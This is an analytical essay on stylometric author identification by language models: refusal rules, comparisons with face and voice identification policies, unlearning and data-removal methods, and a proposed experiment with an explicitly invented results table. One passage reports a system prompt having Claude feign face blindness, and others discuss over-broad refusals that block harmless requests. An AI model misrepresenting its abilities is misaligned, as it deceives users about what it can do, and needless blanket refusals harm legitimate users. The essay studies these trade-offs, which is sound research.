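Many people have good reasons to ask who wrote something. A literary scholar may want to know who wrote an unsigned story in a Victorian magazine, or want a second opinion on whether Baum or Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. A publisher may suspect that a submitted manuscript is someone else's work. Losing these answers doesn't count as a capability cost under the rules in the first section, but the scholar and the publisher are still worse off without them.

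But naming authors could expose the people Desai and colleagues consider most at risk. Reviewers could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected, and forum users could face harassment. The danger is greatest for whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, whose safety may depend on staying anonymous.

A biographer and a manager with a leaked memo can send almost the same request to identify an author. Whether an answer would do harm depends mainly on why the user wants the name, and the text seldom reveals that. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that models declined only overt requests to unmask someone, and attributes this to the task's ambiguity.

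A developer could widen the rule to cover any request that compares writing styles, but then the model would also refuse the editor with the uneven essay and the teacher checking a student's work. That would be a loss of capability, and it would support the first of the four claims, that suppressing the answer alone causes some loss. Desai and colleagues didn't test whether the refusals they found spread to requests like these.

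When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate rule can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions about authorship come from people who want to expose someone. A rule that blocks 90% of those and 10% of the others would block 45 harmful requests and 95 harmless ones. Lowering the 10% to 2% would reduce the blocked harmless requests to 19, but would require much more information about who is asking and why.

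The alternative is to base the rule on the text, so that the model could say who wrote old or published works and decline for the rest. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for song lyrics, poems and passages from books. According to Willison, Anthropic uses the system prompt for Fable 5.1 to tell the model not to reproduce them and to offer to describe or analyse the work instead. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, and the model must rely on its own knowledge of the date, whatever the user claims.

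To apply that exemption, the model has to recognise the poem. Similarly, a model that names Dickens but refuses to name a living blogger has to identify the author before it can answer or refuse. Selective refusal therefore depends on the ability to recognise authors, and a developer who removed that ability could no longer offer the scholar an exception.

### The same restriction on faces and voices

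Developers have long restricted image models from identifying people. In the 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI tested requests to identify people in photographs, including celebrities, members of Congress and less public people, represented by employees. The model refused more than 98% of the time. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

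Anthropic's documentation from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet period likewise stated that Claude could not be used to name people in images and would refuse to do so. The same page showed programmers how to send Claude a picture with the request "Describe this image," so the restriction applied to naming people and left description available.

Such documents don't always distinguish a refusal from an inability. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* states that Amazon's Nova models "do not support the capability" to name people in images, which suggests that they can't, but then states that they will refuse to do so.

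Anthropic once had Claude present a refusal to identify people as an inability. In a system prompt quoted by Willison (2024), it told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and never to imply that it recognised anyone. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person, but without confirming that the person was in the picture. This approach avoids a practical problem, which is that a model that declines only when it recognises a face reveals that it has recognised someone. But it also gives users a false impression of what the model can do. Willison wondered whether Claude might be better with faces through the API, where that prompt didn't apply.

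Only some models have this restriction. Among 2025 models shown a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, GPT-4.1 declined to identify them, Claude Sonnet 4 only described the scene, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL named both.

The restriction on naming people in photographs is a good precedent for withholding names while keeping description, but the documents don't report whether descriptions got worse after the developers added it. A request to name a stranger in a photograph is also usually easy to tell from a request to describe the picture, whereas even a request to compare two passages of text can lead to a name.

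OpenAI's rule for voices is closer to the problem with prose. According to the system card for GPT-4o, a model that accepts speech, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people by voice but to keep identifying the sources of famous quotations. The card is quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records AI companies' policies. Under this rule, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but decline to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

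The equivalent rule for text would let a model name an author from the content but not from the style. In a recording, content and voice are partly separate, since the same words can be spoken in any voice, but an essay's words carry both its content and its style. A model under such a rule might therefore be unable to determine which of them had led to the name, or whether the rule allowed it to answer.

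## Can unlearning or data removal delete attribution and leave writing skill intact?

A model that refuses to name authors still has the knowledge needed to name them. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from an existing model, and training-data removal is meant to keep the next model from learning it. None of the studies below used either method to remove a model's ability to name authors and then measured how well it wrote, and it isn't clear that anyone has. In the closest experiment, researchers made a small model much worse at imitating certain books, and its imitations of the books they wanted to keep also became less faithful.

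### One author, every author or the whole skill

The smallest thing a developer could try to remove is the link between one author's name and style. For example, a blogger might ask a company to make its model stop recognising her. The forget set would contain her texts paired with her name, and almost everything else could go into the retain set. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, suggests removing one person's style by training a copy of the model further on that style, measuring how the weights change and subtracting the change from the original model. This would target the style itself, so the model might lose the ability to write like the blogger as well as to name her.

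Removing the link for every author is harder, because a developer can't list everyone. Unlearning a forget set of, say, a thousand bloggers would also have to stop the model from naming other authors. That may not happen if the model stores each link separately, but if it uses a general procedure to get from prose to a name, disrupting that procedure could protect authors the developer didn't list.

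The largest target for unlearning is style recognition as a general skill, and success there is hard to define. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) treats the ideal result of unlearning as the model a developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. If the target is one blogger, the retain set is just the original training text without her posts. Style recognition has no such retain set, because every human text is an example of somebody's style.

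A named fact is easier to unlearn for the same reason. The name of a film's director appears in a limited number of passages, and the model can do nearly all its other work without it. A sense of style helps the model predict words in almost any text, so almost any text used to preserve its other abilities will also reinforce its sense of style.

### How negative preference optimisation works

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a widely used unlearning method from 2024. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only rejected answers, which are the contents of the forget set. It makes them less likely and is meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

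To use NPO against attribution, a developer would first save a copy of the original model. The developer would then show both models an unsigned text, ask who wrote it and read off the probability that each assigns to the correct name. If *r* is the new model's probability divided by the original's, the loss on the forget set is

*L* = (2/*β*) × the average of ln(1 + *r*^*β*)

Here *β* is a positive constant. The loss falls only when *r* falls, so training makes the correct names less likely. In the same step, the developer adds a second loss on the retain set, which penalises the model for getting worse at those examples or for drifting from the original model's answers.

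The formula also controls how hard each example pushes. The slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the name's probability is

*w* = 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*)

At the start, *r* and *w* are both 1. With *β* = 1, *w* falls to 0.18 once the name is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The method therefore pushes less against each name as that name becomes less likely. With *β* = 0.1, *w* would still be 0.77 after the same hundredfold drop, so a small *β* means more aggressive unlearning.

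An older method, gradient ascent, keeps updating the model at full strength. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), researchers used it to make a small model forget Harry Potter text, and the model then responded to sentences from the book by repeating the word "Harry". It no longer reproduced the book, but it couldn't continue the sentences either.

The effect of NPO depends on both its formula and what the developer treats as the rejected answer. If the rejected answer is the author's name, given a text, NPO lowers *P*(*a* | *t*), which the model needs for attribution. If it is the text, given a name, NPO lowers *P*(*t* | *a*), which the model needs for imitation. The experiments on reversed facts suggest that a model can have one ability without the other, so a developer who wants to keep imitation by name should target only attribution.

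Making a name unlikely doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. The lost probability has to go to other answers, so the model might learn to recognise the blogger and name someone else. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss alone is a poor guide to forgetting. They used several methods to unlearn one type of image in a simple digit-recognition task, and compared models that did equally badly on the forget set. The models still gave very different outputs from one another, and all of them differed from a model retrained without the data.

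### How damage spreads to other tasks

Many unlearning methods minimise some version of *R* − *ρF*, where *R* is the loss on the retain set, *F* is the loss on the forget set and *ρ* controls how strongly the method pushes the model to do badly on the forget set. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far this leaves each output of a simple linear model from the output of the ideal retrained model.

Suppose the forget set has one example, *f*, and the developer wants to know what happens to another example, *a*. Their result implies that

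error on *a* / error on *f* = (**x**ₐᵀ**H**⁻¹**x**_f) / (**x**_fᵀ**H**⁻¹**x**_f)

Each **x** lists the features of an example, and **H** measures how strongly the retain set constrains each feature. The ratio is large when the two examples share features that the retain set constrains only weakly.

Suppose naming the blogger uses two features, her sentence rhythm and the link from that rhythm to her name, while editing her essay uses only the rhythm. The features are then (1, 1) for naming and (1, 0) for editing. If the retain set protects both features equally, the ratio is 1/2, so the error on editing is half the error on naming. If the retain set protects rhythm nine times as strongly as the link, the ratio falls to 1/10.

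A retain set full of editing, comparison and imitation tasks might therefore protect a model's writing even if naming authors uses some of the same features. But the developer has to think of the right tasks in advance, and a language model is far from linear. Zhao and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear models by approximation, and checked their formulas on small image-recognition models. They also propose measuring the overlap before unlearning, which would give the developer some warning that a forget set is likely to cause damage elsewhere.

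Removing fine style recognition would be very risky for the same reason. The examples in the forget set would depend on rhythm, and so would much of the retain set. Protecting rhythm more strongly would then prevent the unlearning from working.

### Unlearning the style of Dutch books

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, came closest to testing these ideas on real prose. They asked whether a model's output could resemble a book enough to raise questions under EU copyright law, which can protect an author's expressive choices as well as exact wording.

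Scharrenberg and Sun took works by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 and had other models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. They made about 500 question-and-answer pairs from these passages. Each question described a scene and asked for it in the style of the work or its author, and the answer was the matching passage, about 200 to 800 tokens long. They trained separate Dutch and English versions of Llama 3.2, a small model with one billion parameters, on all the pairs. They then used NPO to make each version forget about 130 of the pairs, with a retain set of about 350 to preserve the rest of what it had learned. The forget set included every book by some authors and only certain books by others.

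A second model, GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the original passage and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. It compared writing style on features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and rhythm, and narrative voice on features such as point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. The table shows the results for English.

| Measure | Before training on the books | After training on the books | After unlearning |
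|---|---|---|---|
| Style and narrative voice, forget set | 0.18 | 1.00 | About 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Style and narrative voice, retain set | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.82 for style, 0.86 for voice |
| Passages reproduced exactly, forget set | Almost none | Almost all | None |
| Passages reproduced exactly, retain set | Almost none | All | 55% |

NPO made the model's outputs much less similar to the books in the forget set, but some still matched the books closely in certain respects, especially in their characters and fictional worlds. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning leaves detectable traces of style.

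The scores are less informative about style than they look, because the trained models had learned to recite passages. An exact copy of a passage matches its style, so the fall from 1.00 to about 0.3 may mostly show that the model forgot the passages. The remaining traces are also hard to interpret. Scharrenberg and Sun gave the original model prompts about general scenarios and themes, but gave the unlearned model questions from its training, which mentioned characters and settings from the books. Those details alone could make the output more similar to the passage.

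The drop in scores on the retain set is evidence that the damage spread. The English model reproduced every passage in that set exactly before unlearning and 55% of them afterwards, and its style score fell by 0.17. The Dutch model's exact matches fell from 95% to 45%, and its style score from 0.95 to 0.83. Statistical tests did not show that any of the set's similarity scores had stayed within 0.1 of their earlier level.

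The English outputs that were not exact copies were probably still partly copied, so their high style scores don't show that style survived better than wording. If the exact copies all scored 1 for style, the other 45% must have averaged about 0.60, twice the original model's score. The same calculation with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences where 1 is a perfect match, gives them an average of about 0.49. A model that reproduces half a passage will keep much of its style without any separate knowledge of that style.

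It is also unclear whether the losses on the retain set would matter to someone who wanted a good writing assistant. Such an assistant doesn't need to recite a Dutch novel, and a developer worried about copyright might welcome the change. To show damage to writing skill, the researchers needed to test the models on something new, such as a scene that none of the authors wrote or an essay that needed editing. They did not report tests of general ability. They also had no control model trained to unlearn something unrelated, so the drop on the retain set could come from the extra training in general.

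The experiment lowered *P*(*t* | *a*), the probability of a text given a request for its author's style. The researchers never showed the model an unsigned passage and asked who wrote it, so we don't know whether it could still name these authors after unlearning. The results show that removing imitation of some books can weaken imitation of others, but they don't show what removing attribution would do.

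### What can remain after unlearning

A model can pass a test on the forget set and still retain much of what the developer wanted to remove. Scharrenberg and Sun cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues in which models that seemed to have unlearned copyrighted works could still reproduce related material, such as fan fiction based on them.

Xu and colleagues tested unlearning when the training data also contains texts similar to the ones a developer wants to remove. They trained a language model on questions and answers that included several paraphrases of the same items, then used NPO and other methods to remove the originals. Most methods failed to remove what the model had learned from the paraphrases, and the paraphrases could also stop the model from forgetting the originals. With image models, some of the target's influence remained even after the researchers retrained from scratch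 without it. It helped to add training that makes a model more robust to small changes, but the problem also depends partly on how removal is defined, since the developer never asked to remove the similar examples.

For an author, the similar examples would include reposted articles, long quotations and work by people who write in a similar style. If the blogger's posts were in the forget set but a newspaper had quoted ten of them at length, the model could still connect her prose with her name. The developer could search for the quotations and add them, but would probably not want to add the work of people who write like her.

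Unlearned abilities can also come back. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which further training or adversarial testing reversed superficial forgetting. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can train them however they like. A company could also restore the ability by accident if it made a model unlearn a thousand names and later trained it on new signed articles. These studies did not involve authorship, and a link between a name and a style might be easier or harder to restore than a fact.

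### Removing names from the training data

A developer could try to keep a model from learning authors' names in the first place, rather than make it forget them later. The simplest filter would strip bylines, usernames and signatures from the training text but keep the prose. The model would still see a wide range of styles and could learn to continue, compare and edit them. In theory, this is the cleanest way to remove the link between names and styles without harming the model's skill with style.

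Removing names from the training data would probably work best for people whose names appear only next to their own writing. If a Reddit user's comments stayed in the data without the username, the model might learn that some comments share a style without learning whose style it is. But usernames also appear in other people's replies, so the filter would have to find them there too.

Names inside the prose are harder to remove. Desai and colleagues looked at 106 public journal reviews in which reviewers cited their own work, and found that 82 gave the reviewer's name in the citation. If a scientist writes "as we showed in Smith and Lee" in paper after paper, deleting the bylines still leaves a strong clue to who wrote them. Desai and colleagues also mention a 2003 study in which Hill and Provost used only a paper's citations to identify its authors, and succeeded 40% to 45% of the time.

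A filter that misses a few names may leave more of the model's ability to recognise authors than its error rate suggests. Suppose a columnist has 1,000 signed columns in the training data and the filter removes 99% of the bylines. The model would still see ten signed columns. If it had learned her style from the other 990, those ten might be enough to link that style to her name. Nobody has measured how many signed texts a model needs, so a developer can't assume that removing 99% of the names removes 99% of the attribution ability.

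Famous writers would be almost impossible to hide in this way. A model trained on *Bleak House* without its title page would still learn from encyclopedias and essays that Dickens wrote it. It could recognise a passage, recall the title and then the author. Critics also quote novelists at length and describe their habits, which links a name to a style without any byline. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove book titles, reviews, literary criticism and much of what people have written about authors.

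Deleting what people have written about authors would remove a lot of literary knowledge, even if the model could still edit prose perfectly. The model might no longer be able to explain why critics compare two novelists, correctly attribute a quotation or help a student find the source of an idea. It would also do worse when asked to imitate a named author. A more sensible filter would leave published books and public figures alone and remove names from forums, blogs and comments. It would protect private people better than it would protect columnists, though it would also remove credit from bloggers who want readers to find their work.

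### Limiting or rewriting each author's text

*SoK* suggests limiting how much text by each author goes into the training data. The Reddit results give some reason to expect this to help, since Claude Fable 5.2 named frequent posters far more often than occasional ones.

Limiting the data to 50 posts per person might not make a frequent poster as hard to name as an occasional one. Frequent posters may be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as returning to the same subjects, and other users mention them more often. The study counted posts in one forum over one year, while a model's training data may include a decade of the same person's writing from elsewhere. To apply the limit, the developer would also need to know which texts share an author, which is easy for one Reddit account but difficult across several websites.

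The harm would depend on whose text the developer removed. Losing most of a prolific commenter's jokes might not matter, but losing most of an expert's programming answers could make the model worse at programming. A limit of 50,000 words on Dickens would exclude most of his work.

More drastically, *SoK* proposes rewriting the training text in a generic style, so that the model would get the information in each text without the author's way of putting it. The model would still learn who works on which subject, and could name researchers from what they write about. Such subject clues may be why rewording papers did so little to stop Claude Opus 5.5 from identifying their authors.

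The harm to style could be much greater. A prompting experiment gives a rough idea of what a model loses when it sees only neutralised writing. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets for 250 Twitter users, guided by each person's earlier tweets. Two other models compared the paraphrases with the original tweets and preferred the paraphrases 49.7% of the time, about what one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference.

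Arefin and Hammad then had Claude neutralise the earlier tweets and used the new versions to guide the paraphrases. The judges rated the tweets' meaning as preserved 94.8% of the time, but their preference for Claude's paraphrases fell to 13.0%. A smaller test with human judges showed the same pattern.

Arefin and Hammad conclude that the features that make a text sound like its author are the same ones that make the author identifiable. Their experiment can't fully support this, because the neutral versions also lacked personal details, cultural references and specialist terms, so some of the drop may come from missing content. They also changed only the prompt, so Claude kept what it had learned about style. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that a model can't imitate a voice that has been removed from the samples. A model trained entirely on neutral text would have a more serious problem,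 because it might be unable to imitate a distinctive voice even when a user supplied one.

### How to measure the cost of removing attribution

A direct test would compare three copies of a model: one with its ability to name authors suppressed, one left unchanged and one put through an equal amount of unrelated unlearning. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) sets a precedent for measuring related abilities together by studying imitation, verification and attempts to disguise an author's style in a single framework. The proposed test would also measure naming and editing, and would change the model itself.

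The researchers would start with 400 authors whom the model can already identify from unpublished writing, using the model's own familiarity ratings to help find them. Results for familiar authors are also stable. In the repeated runs by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right all five times for 92.7% of comments from the Reddit users most familiar to it, so a failure after unlearning would rarely be due to chance.

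The forget set would contain texts by 200 of these authors, paired with their names. The other 200 would show whether unlearning also affects authors outside the set. A third group of authors, unknown to the model, would provide the texts for testing imitation from samples.

The control model would unlearn a task with the same form but no connection to writing style, such as naming rivers from descriptions of their courses. It would get the same number of examples and training steps as the other model, and the same retain set. The researchers would continue only if its ability to name rivers fell about as far as the other model's ability to name authors.

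Separate programs and human readers would judge the writing, because a model that has lost its sense of style might also be a poor judge of it. The original model would have to be good at keeping a writer's voice, or it would have little skill to lose. Every number in the table is invented. Scores are out of 100, and the last column is the control's score minus the score after unlearning authors.

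| Task | Original model | Control, after unlearning rivers | After unlearning authors | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming authors in the forget set | 80 | 78 | 6 | 72 |
| Naming authors outside the forget set | 80 | 78 | 31 | 47 |
| Choosing authors in the forget set from four names | 88 | 85 | 49 | 36 |
| Judging whether two texts share an author | 84 | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| Describing tone | 91 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
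| Imitating unknown authors from samples | 62 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Imitating known authors by name | 55 | 53 | 24 | 29 |
| Editing for consistency | 82 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Matching plagiarised text to sources | 95 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Finding plagiarism from changes of style | 74 | 72 | 69 | 3 |

In this example, unlearning authors reduced the score for consistency editing from 82 to 76. The control also lost two points, so removing attribution accounts for only four of the six points lost.

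Whether the four-point gap in editing is real depends on the number of essays. With 100 essays per model, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. With 2,000, the margin would be about 2.6 points. The editing gap would then be hard to explain by chance, but chance could still explain the two-point gap in comparing texts. The researchers should also repeat the unlearning several times, because two runs of the same method can damage different things.

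The loss on imitation by name is much larger. This would suggest that unlearning how to name a text's author had also damaged the model's ability to imitate an author from a name. If imitation by name had stayed near 53, the two abilities would look largely separate.

Random guessing on the multiple-choice test would score 25, so a score of 49 would mean that the model still recognised about 32% of the authors, although it named only 6% when asked directly. A small loss on editing would therefore prove little, because the model would still have much of its ability to recognise authors. The researchers would need to repeat the test with stronger unlearning and measure the loss again. If the loss stayed at about 4 points as recognition fell from 32% to 5%, the remaining knowledge of authors would seem to contribute little to editing. If the loss rose to 15 points, with no similar rise in the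 control, the two abilities would look entangled.

Finally, the researchers would try to restore the model's ability to name authors. They would retrain it on texts and names for 100 of the authors it had unlearned, then test it on the other 100. The retraining data would contain no information about how those other authors write, so if the model's score on them jumped from 6 to 55, most of the links between names and writing must have survived the unlearning. The small loss in editing skill would then have come from hiding the ability to name authors rather than removing it.
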